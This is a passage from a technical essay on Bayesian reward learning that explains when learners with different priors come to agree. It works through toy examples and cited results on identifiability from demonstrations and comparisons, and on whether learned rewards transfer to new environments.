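| 80 per cent | 1.2 | 1.7 answers | 6.7 answers |
| 95 per cent | 3.8 | 1.1 answers | 2.2 answers |

At 50 per cent the relative entropy is zero and neither learner ever learns anything.

Relative entropy also depends on which reward is true. Suppose everyone the child asks answers like the bank's recruiter, who says "doctor" half the time if the doctor reward is right and never otherwise. If the banker reward is right, each answer doubles the odds on it, so the relative entropy is 1 bit per answer. If the doctor reward is right, the relative entropy is infinite, because a single "doctor" answer rules out the banker reward and gives the same posterior to every learner that gave the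 doctor reward a nonzero prior. The first "doctor" answer takes two answers on average.

Cripps (2024), in *The Asymptotic Cost of Complexity*, notes that a Bayesian who sees independent signals of the same kind learns to tell any two hypotheses apart at an exponential rate. With infinitely many hypotheses, the speed also depends on the size of the set, which Cripps measures by metric entropy (roughly, the logarithm of the number of small regions needed to cover the set).

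A gives the doctor reward probability 0.1, so if that reward is right, the probability A gives to any series of answers is at least a tenth of the true one. The relative entropy between the truth and A's predictions can then never exceed log₂(10), or 3.3 bits, however many answers there are. For B the limit is 0.3 bits, and for C there is no limit. *Entropy bounds on Bayesian learning* (Gossner and Tomala, 2008) proves that this relative entropy bounds the average error of a learner's predictions. Since A's total is capped, its average error must shrink towards zero as the answers accumulate.

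Policies usually coincide long before beliefs do, because a policy changes only when the mean reward crosses the boundary of a cone. A and B have the same policy from a surplus of four on, but their probabilities don't agree to within 0.001 until the surplus reaches seven, which takes 11.7 answers on average. The gap is bigger in QuantEcon's simulation of a coin that lands heads 65 per cent of the time. One observer starts out expecting 11 per cent heads and the other 89 per cent. After about two dozen flips, both would typically choose heads in an even-odds bet on the next flip. After 600 flips, they differ by only about 0.01 on the next flip, but the largest difference in their probabilities for future events is still 0.23.

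High stakes can reduce this head start. If the money paid 1,000 under the banker reward, A would switch only once the surplus reached seven, and B once it reached four.

### Agreeing without being right

A and B agree before they ask anyone, but both are wrong if the doctor reward is right. Theorems about unlimited answers don't apply to a learner that stops asking at this point.

Learners can also agree on a mistake, however much evidence they get. Suppose the child should become a teacher, but neither A nor B has that reward on its list. The people they ask say "doctor" 60 per cent of the time and "banker" otherwise, while A and B still assume that people are right 80 per cent of the time. The surplus of "doctor" answers over "banker" answers grows by 0.2 per answer on average. B first takes the stethoscope after 5 answers on average and A after 20, and both become almost certain of the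 doctor reward. QuantEcon explains that when the truth is missing from the list, the posterior concentrates on the candidate whose predictions are closest to the truth in relative entropy.

If the people instead say "doctor" exactly half the time, the two candidates are equally close. The surplus then has no tendency to rise or fall, and with probability 1 it returns to every value infinitely often. A and B therefore keep switching between agreement and disagreement forever, although they see the same answers and give positive probability to the same rewards. This doesn't contradict Blackwell and Dubins, because both learners gave probability zero to a long-run share of one half.

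## What demonstrations and comparisons leave undetermined

Learners A and B converged with unlimited answers because the banker and doctor rewards made different answers likely. Evidence doesn't always distinguish rewards this way. Suppose the child, instead of asking for advice, watches an older cousin who has the same reward function and always acts optimally. If the cousin walks past the stethoscope and takes the money, the doctor reward must be wrong. But the cousin would take the money on every visit whether it was worth 10 or 0.5. These two versions of the banker reward are *indistinguishable* because they produce exactly the same data from this source.

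### How a prior survives unlimited data

In the odds form of Bayes' rule, data change the relative probability of two rewards only through the likelihood ratio. If the two rewards are indistinguishable, this ratio is 1 for any data, so the posterior ratio equals the prior ratio. A learner that starts out thinking a payoff of 10 is three times as likely as a payoff of 0.5 will still think so after watching the cousin a million times.

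A *cell* is a reward together with all the rewards that are indistinguishable from it. Economists call the true reward's cell the identified set. If the list of candidates is finite and the answer model is correct, unlimited data reduce the probability outside the true reward's cell to zero. Inside the cell, the posterior is the prior rescaled to sum to 1. *Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models based on Support Function* (2012) and *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2026) prove similar results for continuous quantities, where the posterior concentrates around the identified set. The 2026 paper therefore puts a prior only on the choice probabilities, which the data can determine, and reports the whole set of parameters that fit them.

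A learner can still change its mind about something the data don't determine. Suppose it thinks banking and medicine equally likely, and believes that 90 per cent of people suited to banking care strongly about their career, compared with 20 per cent of people suited to medicine. After it sees the cousin take the money, its probability of strong feelings rises from 0.55 to 0.9, although the cousin would have behaved the same way with weak feelings. The data only moved probability from medicine to banking, and left the 9:1 odds of strong feelings among people suited to banking unchanged. A learner with the opposite stereotype would have gone from 0.55 to 0.2 on the same evidence. *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (Florens and Simoni, 2021) shows that a prior can sometimes make data informative about a quantity that the data alone could not determine. The extra information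 comes from the prior, so learners with different priors needn't agree on it.

### When the surviving prior makes no difference

The child doesn't need to know whether the money is worth 10 or 0.5, because it should take the money in both cases. This suggests a general condition for agreement. Let us say that a prior *allows the truth* if it gives positive probability to at least one reward in the true reward's cell, so that unlimited data never contradict it. Then, with unlimited data and a correct answer model:

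*All priors that allow the truth lead to the same set of optimal policies exactly when all rewards in the true reward's cell have the same set of optimal policies.*

To prove that the condition is sufficient, suppose that every reward in the cell has the same set of optimal policies, Π. After unlimited data, the learner plans with a weighted average of rewards from the cell, so the value of a policy is the same weighted average of its values under those rewards. Under each reward, the policies in Π all have the highest possible value and every other policy has a lower one, so the policies in Π also have the highest average value. The learner's set of optimal policies is therefore Π, whatever weights its prior gives the rewards.

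To prove that the condition is necessary, suppose the cell contains rewards R₁ and R₂ with different sets of optimal policies, and that one learner's prior puts all its probability on R₁ while another's puts it all on R₂. Both priors allow the truth, and no data from this source will change either of them, so the learners will always have different sets of optimal policies.

Such extreme priors are convenient for the proof, but a learner that gives other rewards a small probability will usually behave the same way. The exception involves ties. Under a reward of zero everywhere, all policies are equally good, so a learner that gives this reward a probability of 0.99 and the banker reward 0.01 still takes the money. If every prior must give some probability to the true reward, it is enough to require the weaker condition that every policy optimal under the true reward is also optimal under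 every other reward in its cell.

A better rule for choosing among the rewards in a cell wouldn't help. Skalse (2025) proves in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that when a learner picks one reward that fits the data, the rule it uses to pick makes no difference to whether the data source is good enough. Every true reward in the cell produces the same data, so the learner makes the same choice for all of them. If two of those rewards have different optimal policies, the choice must be wrong for at least one of them.

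### What each kind of data determines

Skalse and colleagues worked out the cells for the most common sources of data. They treat a source as a function f that takes a reward function and returns the unlimited data it would produce. This function divides the space of all reward functions into cells, a division known as a partition. An application, such as finding the optimal policies, is also a function of the reward, g, and has a partition of its own. The source is good enough for the application if each of its cells fits inside one of the application's cells:

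f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

Skalse and colleagues write this as f ≤ g and call f "no more ambiguous than" g. When g returns the set of optimal policies, f ≤ g means that the agreement condition holds for every possible true reward. The same order can compare two sources of data. Sometimes neither is ≤ the other, and then using both leaves less ambiguity than using either alone.

They describe the cells by listing the changes to a reward that leave the data the same. Below, R(s, a, s′) is the reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′. The simplest change is *positive scaling*, which multiplies every reward by the same positive number.

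*Potential shaping* gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and changes the reward to R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Suppose γ is 0.9, one corridor on the child's grid has a potential of 2, and every other square has a potential of 0. Entering the corridor adds 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 to the reward. Leaving it on the next turn subtracts 2, which discounting reduces to 1.8, so the detour gains nothing. Over a whole trajectory, the added terms cancel except for the starting state's potential. The policy doesn't affect the starting state, so potential shaping never changes which policies are optimal.

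*Redistribution over successor states* moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average the same. If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, rewards of 3 and −1 have the same average as rewards of 1 and 1. This doesn't affect which policy is optimal as long as the probabilities stay the same, but it can if the learner later acts in an environment where the probabilities are different.

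*Optimality-preserving changes* are the broadest group. They turn R₁ into R₂ if there is a number Ψ(s) for each state such that

E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality exactly when the action is optimal under R₁. Ψ(s) is then the value of state s under R₂. We can choose any values for Ψ and make the bad actions as bad as we like, provided they stay worse than the good ones.

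In the table, a trajectory is a complete sequence of states and actions, and a fragment is a finite piece of one. "Boltzmann" means that the probability of a choice grows exponentially with its value.

| Source of unlimited data | Changes to the reward that leave the data the same | Enough for an optimal policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal demonstrations that include every optimal action in every state | All optimality-preserving changes | Yes |
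| Boltzmann-rational demonstrations in every state | Potential shaping and redistribution over successor states | Yes |
| Noisy (Boltzmann) comparisons of fragments | Only changes to transitions that can't happen | Yes |
| Noisy (Boltzmann) comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping with the same potential in every starting state, and changes to unreachable transitions | Yes |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | Positive scaling and changes to impossible transitions; in some environments, any change that keeps the order of the rewards and which of them are zero | Not always |
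| Noiseless comparisons of whole trajectories | At least potential shaping with the same potential in every starting state, positive scaling and changes to unreachable transitions; more in some environments | Not always |

Of the sources that are good enough, optimal demonstrations leave the most undetermined about the reward function. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* how little one can infer from them. For example, a reward function that assigns 1 to whatever the expert does and 0 to everything else fits the demonstrations perfectly. A learner that adopts it has learned nothing about careers but still acts optimally as long as the environment stays the same.

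The "yes" for optimal demonstrations also requires the expert to show every optimal action. If two routes to the money are equally good and the cousin always takes the left one, the learner can't tell whether the right one is worse. Skalse proves that such demonstrations leave even the set of optimal policies undetermined. This does little harm in practice, since a learner that wrongly rules out the right-hand route can still take the left-hand one, which is optimal.

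An expert who makes mistakes can reveal more. A Boltzmann-rational expert chooses action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(β × value of a), where β measures how reliably the expert picks the better action. The logarithm of the ratio of two actions' probabilities is therefore β times the difference in their values. If β is 1 and the cousin takes the money 88 per cent of the time and the stethoscope 12 per cent, the money must be worth about 2 more than the stethoscope.

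This only reveals differences between actions in the same state. Cao and colleagues studied a similar expert, who maximises reward plus an entropy bonus with weight λ. They proved that for an observed policy π and *any* choice of a value v(s) for each state, exactly one reward function fits:

R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)].

This is because the reward has more unknowns than the policy can determine. With 25 squares and 5 actions, the reward consists of 125 numbers. The action probabilities in each square add up to 1, so the policy gives only four independent numbers per square, or 100 in total. That leaves 25 undetermined, one per square, and potential shaping accounts for all of them.

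More recent work has extended this result without removing the ambiguity. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) emphasises that the ambiguity remains however rich the data are. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a version of the result for general, possibly continuous, states and actions. *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* (2026) finds the same limit in a method that learns from demonstrations. The method ranks the actions within each state exactly but can't compare one state with another.

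The two kinds of demonstrations differ more if the learner might not find the best policy. Skalse shows that Boltzmann-rational demonstrations determine how *all* policies rank in the same environment. Optimal demonstrations do so only in the trivial case of one state and two actions. If the grid also had a paintbrush on it, the child couldn't learn whether the stethoscope is better than the paintbrush by watching the cousin take the money.

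### A ranking and a gamble

Even noiseless comparisons, in which the person never makes a mistake, can leave learners in permanent disagreement. Suppose a person prefers outcome x to y and y to z, and says so every time. Learners with different priors may still disagree about whether to choose y for certain or a gamble that gives x or z with equal probability.

If z is worth 0 and x is worth 1, the gamble is worth 0.5 and y is worth some number u between 0 and 1. The ranking is the same for every u in this range, so all these rewards are in one cell, but y is the better choice only if u is above 0.5. A learner whose prior puts y at 0.7 takes y, while a learner whose prior puts it at 0.3 takes the gamble. Each expects the other to lose 0.2 on every choice, but neither will ever have a reason to change, however often they ask the person to compare x, y and z.

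Without the gamble, the ranking would be enough, because both learners would take x whenever they could get it, and y if only y and z were available. The gamble causes a problem because the learner must weigh a gain against a loss when it knows only their order. Skalse and colleagues list noiseless comparisons as the exception among the common sources of data, and trace the failure to environments that involve chance.

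Comparisons over time can sometimes show how much better one option is than another. In one example, an environment has a single state and two actions, and taking the better action once is exactly as good as taking the other twice. With a discount rate of 0.9, the better action must be worth 1.9 times as much as the other, so the comparisons determine everything except the overall scale. This works only if such exact matches exist and the person recognises them.

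A more direct solution is to ask the person about gambles, using the standard gamble method. If they say that y is better than an even chance of x or z, then u is above 0.5 and both learners should take y. A learner that had ruled out such values of u would need a new prior. Skalse and colleagues show that a complete ranking of lotteries over trajectories determines the reward up to positive scaling, potential shaping with the same potential in every starting state, and changes to the reward on unreachable transitions. None of these affects the optimal policy.

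Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, found the same problem in training language models on human comparisons. Suppose a model has three strategies for answering three equally common questions, but can't tell the questions apart, so it must use one strategy for all of them. Strategy A is worth 1 on the first two questions and 0 on the third. Strategy B is worth 0 on the first two and 1 on the third. Strategy C comes second on all three. If C is worth 0.9 on each question, its total is 2.7 and it is the best choice. If it is worth 0.1 on each, its total is 0.3 and A is best, with a total of 2. The rankings on each question are the same in both cases, so they can't determine which strategy is best when the model, as in a gamble, doesn't know which question will come up.

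The usual training method amounts to a voting rule called the Borda count, which gives a strategy one point for every strategy it beats on each question. A gets 4 points, C gets 3 and B gets 2, so the method chooses A in both cases. Zhao and colleagues prove that no other method can avoid the problem. For any pretrained model and any way of training it on noiseless comparisons, there is some set of values for which the trained model is worse than the best available one by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. So a learner may fail to find even a nearly optimal policy.

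A designer might guard against the worst value of u instead of letting the prior decide. But cautious rules depend on how we scale the candidate rewards, which the ranking doesn't determine. If we fix x at 1 and z at 0, the cautious choice is the gamble, but if we fix y at 1 and z at 0, the cautious choice is y.

Caution raises a further difficulty, which Lim (2026) illustrates in *Partially Identified Ambiguity* with a decision about whether to approve a policy. The decision-maker considers many priors, and the policy's average effect is zero under every one. Approving it therefore looks no worse than rejecting it. But if the decision-maker updates each prior after an informative trial and judges approval by the worst case, they will expect approval to produce a loss, on average over the possible results. Lim shows that this inconsistency disappears exactly when the set of priors expresses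 uncertainty only about what the data can't settle.

### Why mistakes are informative

Now suppose the person sometimes chooses the worse outcome, with Boltzmann noise. The probability of choosing x over y is

exp(βx) / (exp(βx) + exp(βy)),

so the log-odds of the choice are β times the difference in value. With β = 2, the two possible positions of y give different frequencies:

| Comparison | y at 0.7 | y at 0.3 |
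|---|---|---|
| x chosen over y | 65 per cent | 80 per cent |
| y chosen over z | 80 per cent | 65 per cent |
| x chosen over z | 88 per cent | 88 per cent |

People make more mistakes when two outcomes are close in value, so the learner can locate y by checking whether the person confuses it more often with x or with z. If y's true position is 0.7, each comparison of x and y provides about 0.1 bits of evidence against a position of 0.3, so it takes roughly 70 comparisons to move a learner from even odds to 99:1 in favor of 0.7. Any two learners that give both positions some probability will eventually agree.

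If the person is very reliable, the information is still available but harder to collect, because mistakes are rare. At β = 20, someone comparing x with y makes a mistake about once in 400 comparisons if y is at 0.7, and about once in 1.2 million if y is at 0.3. With no noise, the person makes no mistakes in either case, so these comparisons can't distinguish the two values of y.

The learner can infer more than the ranking from noisy answers only because the rate of mistakes depends on the values. If people gave the wrong answer 20 per cent of the time in every comparison, like the parent in the banker example, each entry in the table would be 80 per cent and the learner would learn only the ranking. Skalse and colleagues stress that their results for noisy comparisons depend heavily on the exact form of the noise and on having enough repetitions to measure each frequency precisely.

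*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes that in general many reward functions fit comparisons between actions equally well, and that knowing the reward of one reference action makes the reward function unique. Without that reference, adding the same amount to the rewards of all actions in a state leaves their differences unchanged. Comparisons of fragments avoid this problem in Skalse and colleagues' analysis because they include the empty fragment, in which nothing happens and the reward is 0, but few people have ever been asked to compare a fragment with an empty one.

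A different assumption about the noise can reverse the policy. Suppose the person's impression of each outcome varies from one judgement to the next, following a normal distribution around the outcome's true value, and the person picks whichever outcome seems better at the time. The learner observes that x beats y 69 per cent of the time, y beats z 69 per cent of the time and x beats z 84 per cent of the time. If impressions of all three outcomes vary equally, y must be at 0.5. But if the amount of variation can differ between outcomes, other explanations fit just as well:

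| Position of y | Variance for x | Variance for y | Variance for z | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.10 | gamble |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | tie |
| 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.90 | y |

All three rows produce the same frequencies, so learners with different priors over the variances could disagree forever about whether to gamble. Assuming equal variances would end the disagreement, but no comparison of these outcomes can test that assumption against the alternatives. Learners therefore face a harder problem when they don't know how reliably a person answers.

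*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) studies a reward model that estimates these variances. It proves that comparisons alone can't fix the zero point or the overall scale, but that two extra facts about each outcome are enough to determine both its value and its variance. These facts are the probabilities that the person's impression of the outcome exceeds each of two fixed thresholds, and they give two equations for the two unknowns. One could estimate the probabilities by asking whether the outcome is "acceptable" and whether it is "excellent". Like the questions about gambles, this works by adding a different kind of evidence.

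Even noise that depends on the values may not reveal enough. Zhao and colleagues report that their impossibility result survives when the noise follows a Bradley-Terry model with linear scores. This can happen, for example, if the probability of choosing an answer is its value divided by the total value of the two answers. Comparisons then reveal only the ratios between values. Multiplying every value for one question by 10 would leave the comparisons unchanged but make that question matter ten times as much when choosing a single strategy for all the questions. Boltzmann noise instead reveals the differences between values, which are comparable across questions if β is the same for each.

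The criterion people use to compare fragments also matters. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) cites earlier work showing that the reward is easier to identify if people judge a fragment by its regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best behaviour, than if they judge it by the reward collected along the way.

### Rewards that no experiment reveals

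In the cases so far, a different source of data could have settled the disagreement, but Kosoy's *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* describes a case where no data could. An agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. Under one hypothesis, only the first action leads to a hidden state with a reward of 1, and under the other, only the second does. The agent never sees the reward, and its observations are the same whatever it does. No experiment can provide evidence about which hypothesis is true, even though the two have different optimal policies.

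If learner A gives the first hypothesis a probability of 0.9 and learner B gives it 0.2, A always takes the first action and B always takes the second. Each has a well-defined decision problem, because it can replace the hidden reward with its expected value, as in the theorem about posterior means. A expects to get 0.9 per round and B expects 0.8. An agent that knew the true hypothesis would get 1, so both learners expect to fall short of it in every round.

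Kosoy distinguishes such cases from rewards that merely go unobserved. Someone who donates to prevent malaria in another country may never see the result but could in principle go and check, whereas nobody could check on a being whose existence makes no difference to anything observable. Kosoy proposes considering only *instrumental* reward functions, which depend only on what the agent would observe if it took various actions from its current situation. For any such function, some experiment gives an unbiased estimate of how good the situation was when the experiment began. The experiment may have drawbacks, and may even destroy what it measures. In one of Kosoy's examples, a paperclip maker can check its work only by opening a shutter, which sets off machinery that ruins the paperclips.

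The restriction makes learning possible by removing candidate reward functions, including some that people might want an agent to have. For example, a bodyguard robot may need to block a bullet with its own body, and whether this is worth doing depends on what happens to the person afterwards. If the robot observes nothing after its destruction, it can't distinguish between the outcomes in which it is destroyed, so an instrumental reward function must give them all the same value, whether or not the person survives.

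## Using the learned reward in a new environment

The agreement condition compares rewards within a single environment. Rewards that have the same optimal policies there may have different ones in an environment with different dynamics or new constraints. For example, if someone locks the money away, learners who watched the cousin take it must choose between the stethoscope and the paintbrush using only their priors.

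### Equal averages that come apart

A change in the dynamics can have the same effect. Suppose a child at school can either wait, which pays nothing, or apply for a hospital placement. The two states are school and hospital. A successful application takes the child to the hospital, where the story ends, and a failed one leaves the child at school, free to apply again. Two rewards are possible:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Average if half of applications succeed | Average if one in ten succeeds |
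|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result reward | 3 | −1 | 1 | −0.6 |
| Effort reward | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If half of all applications succeed, the two rewards differ only by redistribution over successor states, so no demonstrations can distinguish them and every learner applies. If the success rate drops to one in ten, the child should wait under the result reward and apply under the effort reward. A learner that assigns the result reward probability 0.9 then expects a reward of −0.44 per application and waits, while one that assigns it 0.2 expects 0.68 and applies.

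Skalse and colleagues proved that this disagreement can be as large as we like. Let τ₁ be the old transition probabilities, τ₂ the new ones, R₁ the true reward and L(s, a) any table of numbers, one for each state and action. Then there is a reward R₂ with

E[R₂(s, a, s′)] = E[R₁(s, a, s′)] under τ₁, for every s and a, and

E[R₂(s, a, s′)] = L(s, a) under τ₂, wherever τ₁(s, a) ≠ τ₂(s, a).

R₂ fits the old data exactly as well as the true reward does, but its average reward for an action in the new environment can be anything wherever the dynamics have changed. The proof treats the rewards for the possible results of one action as unknowns in two linear equations, one for each environment. Two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other, so the equations always have a solution. For instance, a reward of −122.75 for acceptance and 124.75 for rejection makes applying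 worth 100 on average at the lower success rate, while the average at the old rate is still 1.

The theorem applies to every data source that depends on the reward only through the values of actions, including optimal and Boltzmann-rational demonstrations. It does not cover noisy comparisons of fragments, because a person can compare "applied and got in" directly with "applied and was rejected".

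Redistribution is impossible if a reward can depend only on the state and action, not the successor state, but Skalse and colleagues point out that some potential shaping usually remains. This shaping can still cause trouble because the term γΦ(s′) depends on where an action leads, so a change that cancels out under the old dynamics may not cancel out under the new ones.

### Best case, worst case and average

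A learner in a new environment therefore needs a way to choose among the rewards that fit the demonstrations. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) studies this choice when the learner has only demonstrations from one environment. The new environment may differ in its dynamics, starting state and discount rate, and may add a limit on some expected cost.

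They sort existing methods into three groups. Best-case methods, which they say include Choi and Kim's, plan with any one reward that fits. This works if that reward happens to generalise like the true one. Worst-case methods minimise the largest possible loss over all the rewards that fit. The rewards must be bounded, because otherwise scaling a reward up makes the loss infinite for every policy, and the result depends on the bound. The minimisation is also hard to compute in general. Average-case methods minimise the expected loss under a prior. By the mean-reward theorem, this means planning with the average of the rewards that fit.

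Lazzati and Metelli prefer the average, but they found a problem with the usual prior. That prior, proposed by Ramachandran and Amir, is uniform over a cube in which every reward lies between −1 and 1. Lazzati and Metelli use an environment with two states to show that it favours some policies. In the first state, one action keeps the agent there and the other moves it to the second state. In the second state, both actions keep the agent there. There are four deterministic policies, so a prior that favoured none of them would make each one optimal with probability 1/4.

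With a discount rate close to 1, only the reward that the agent ends up collecting forever matters. The policy "stay in the first state, and take action 1 if ever in the second" is then optimal when

r(stay) ≥ r(action 1) ≥ r(action 2).

This is one of six equally likely orderings of three numbers, so its probability is 1/6. In the paper's calculation, the region has volume 8/3 in a cube of volume 16, which is also 1/6. The other policy that stays also has probability 1/6, and the two that move have probability 1/3 each. Before seeing any data, the learner expects the expert to move two times out of three, because the second state offers two chances of a high reward and the first offers one.

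### A prior that treats policies evenly

Their replacement starts from the fact that any reward that makes a policy π optimal has the form

r(s, a) = V(s) − γE[V(s′)] + A(s, a).

V(s) is the optimal value of state s. A(s, a) is the *advantage* of action a, which is zero for the action π takes and zero or negative for every other action. They bound V between −C₁k and C₁k and the advantages between −C₂ and 0, instead of bounding r. The formula stretches volume by different amounts for different policies, and the factor k varies with the policy to correct for this. With n states and m actions, every deterministic policy then gets a region of the same volume, (2C₁)ⁿC₂ⁿ⁽ᵐ⁻¹⁾. They construct similar priors for experts who maximise reward plus an entropy bonus and for Boltzmann-rational experts.

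The average of the rewards that fit the expert's behavior, called the *centroid*, then has a simple formula. For a deterministic expert, V averages to zero, and the advantage of every action the expert rejected averages to −C₂/2. After shifting and rescaling, the centroid assigns 1 to the expert's action and 0 to any other action in the states the expert visited. In unvisited states, it assigns 1/m to every action, because the expert might have taken any of them.

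The table gives the centroids for all three kinds of expert, where π(a | s) is the probability that the expert takes action a in state s. The formulas for the two random experts assume that the expert visits every state. The last column applies Lazzati and Metelli's bounds to an example with 100 states and 5 actions. In this example, each trajectory has at least 100 steps and reaches any given state with probability at least 0.1, random experts take every action at least 5 per cent of the time, and the required confidence in the result is 95 per cent.

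| Expert | Centroid for action a in state s | Trajectories that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal and deterministic | 1 if the expert takes a, 0 if not | 77, for the exact centroid |
| Entropy bonus | log π(a \| s) | 36 million, for an error of at most 0.1 |
| Boltzmann-rational | log [π(a \| s) / highest probability in s] | 84 million, for an error of at most 0.1 |

A deterministic expert reveals its choice the first time it visits a state, but a random one has to visit the state many times before the learner can estimate how often it takes each action. The two large figures may be too low. The theorems divide by the smallest action probability, but the lemmas in their proofs, taken together, require dividing by its square, which would make the figures at least 20 times higher. Either way, the bounds measure the distance to the centroid, and more demonstrations don't bring the centroid closer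 to the expert's true reward.

Lazzati and Metelli ran simulations on a 10-by-10 grid with five actions. In the new environment, every arrow moves the agent the opposite way. One expert, with a discount rate of 0.7, walked right for a few steps and stopped, and they planned with its centroid at discount rates of 0.7 and 0.95. Another expert, with a discount rate of 0.9, acted randomly, and they planned with its centroids at 0.7 and 0.99. In each case, the new policy was similar to one designed to match how often the expert took each action in each state. The main difference was that the centroid weights every visited state equally, however much time the expert spent there.

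Lazzati and Metelli prove that if a deterministic expert visited every state and there are no new constraints, its old policy is optimal under the centroid in *every* new environment. The method therefore replays the expert's actions, which may not serve the expert's goal. Suppose a corridor has five squares, and the right-hand one pays money on every turn spent there. The cousin starts at the left and always presses "right". If someone reverses the controls, a child planning with the centroid still presses "right" and walks away from the money.

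### Whether an even prior is neutral

Suppose a learner has only five candidate rewards, each of which gives reward for being in one particular square. The cousin's behaviour rules out all but the last square, so this learner presses "left" under the reversed controls and reaches the money. It can generalise because its prior is far from even over policies and excludes most of the 32 ways to assign a button to each square. Under an even prior over all 32, the expert's choice in one square carries no information about its choice in any other.

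The cube prior is arguably neutral too, because it treats rewards evenly. In the two-state example, no prior can be both uniform over the cube and even over policies. But Lazzati and Metelli themselves prove that the cube prior is even over deterministic policies on average if the transition probabilities are also drawn uniformly at random. Whenever one environment favours the first of two policies, a mirror-image environment favours the second. The unevenness they object to therefore comes from fixing the environment.

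The paper's own prior is even only in the environment it was built for. In its example, two actions both leave the agent where it is in the old environment, but one of them moves it to another state in the new one. With C₁ = 1 and C₂ = 2, the prior gives the two policies equal weight in the old environment, but weights of 1/3 and 2/3 in the new one. A designer who wants an even prior therefore has to choose which environment it is even in.

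Evenness fixes the total weight of each policy's cone but not how that weight is spread inside the cone. Lazzati and Metelli show that if they change the weights of the cones, the centroid changes only in states the expert never visited. There, each action's reward should be the probability that the expert would have taken it. (Their printed formula gives the probability that the expert would *not* have taken it, which contradicts their own result of 1/m for equal weights.) In visited states, the replaying comes entirely from the spread inside the cone. Two learners could both treat all 32 corridor policies evenly, yet one could put the weight of the "always right" cone on rewards for pressing the button and the other on rewards for reaching the last square. If someone then reversed the controls, the two learners would choose different actions.

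An even prior is therefore just another choice of prior. Lazzati and Metelli present it as a mathematical tool for choosing a policy and don't claim that experts' rewards follow it. They also acknowledge earlier work that found the log-probability reward could fail in new environments.

### When a learned reward carries over

More varied data can ensure that a learned reward transfers to new environments, which a choice of prior can't do. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) consider rewards that depend on the state and action, and experts who maximise reward plus an entropy bonus or a similar term. They had proved in 2023 that a learned reward transfers exactly to a range of environments that includes small changes in every direction if and only if the data determine the reward up to an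 added constant. Adding a constant never changes which policy is best, so when the data meet this condition, learners whose priors allow the true reward will agree in every environment with the same states and actions.

One expert isn't enough for this without restrictions on the reward, because potential shaping remains. A second expert with the same reward but different dynamics can remove it. In the corridor, a second cousin with reversed controls would press "left" to reach the money, and no reward for pressing "right" could explain both cousins. In general, only changes that are potential shaping in both environments survive. These reduce to a constant exactly when

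rank [E − γP⁰, E − γP¹] = 2|S| − 1.

Here |S| is the number of states, P⁰ and P¹ are the two tables of transition probabilities, and E is a table that matches each state-action pair to its state.

With limited data, however, passing this test may not rule out a badly wrong reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example with two states, where the true reward is 1 in the second state and 0 in the first. One expert's actions have no effect on which state it moves to, and the other's have only a tiny effect. The rank condition holds, but the *negative* of the true reward fits the first expert perfectly and the second almost perfectly. In a new environment where the agent can choose to stay in the second state, a learner with the negative reward leaves that state whenever it can. With a discount rate of 0.9, and not counting the entropy bonus, it earns 5.0 on average, while the best policy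 earns 9.5.

They therefore replace the yes-or-no test with an angle θ, which measures how differently the two environments shape rewards. If each expert's behaviour is within ε̂ of optimal under the learned reward, the loss in any new environment is at most

ε̂ / [ησ sin²(θ/2)],

where η and σ are constants that depend on the problem. For small angles, halving θ makes the bound four times as large. The constants can also make it useless in practice. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, a discount rate of 0.9 and an ordinary entropy bonus of weight 1, two of the factors alone multiply to about 2 trillion. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour stress that this is a worst-case guarantee, and a different bonus, based on Tsallis entropy, avoids the exponential growth.

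They also prove that a reward learned from a single expert transfers approximately to environments close enough to the original. This result is compatible with the theorem of Skalse and colleagues because the result assumes a limit on the size of the rewards. If the success rate of the child's applications falls only from 50 to 49 per cent, a reward that fits the old data can still make applying worth −0.6 on average, but it would have to assign 81 to acceptance and −79 to rejection. A prior that excludes such extreme rewards protects the learner against small changes in the environment.

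Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour ran experiments on a windy grid where two experts faced winds from different directions. They varied the chance of a gust from 1 to 100 per cent and the number of demonstrations per expert from a thousand to a million, then tested the learned reward under a third wind direction and in still air with the actions relabelled. More frequent gusts made the experts' environments more different. The learned reward was then closer to the true one, and acting on it lost less of the true reward in both tests.

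## When it is unclear how the person answers

So far, the learners have mostly shared a correct model of how the person answers. In practice, they have to guess that model. Skalse points out that a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions in cognitive science and behavioural psychology, so any usable model will be at least slightly wrong.

Suppose the child's relatives all have the same habit, but the child doesn't know which. Either they are honest and each names the right career with probability 0.8, or they tease and each names the wrong one with probability 0.8. Learner A thinks they are honest with probability 0.05, and learner B with probability 0.95. A run of "doctor" answers then has two equally good explanations: the doctor reward with honest relatives, or the banker reward with teasing ones. If q is the prior probability of honesty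 and n is the surplus of "doctor" answers,

odds on the banker reward = prior odds × [q + (1 − q)4ⁿ] / [q4ⁿ + (1 − q)].

| Surplus of "doctor" answers | A's probability of the banker reward | B's probability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.07 | 0.90 |
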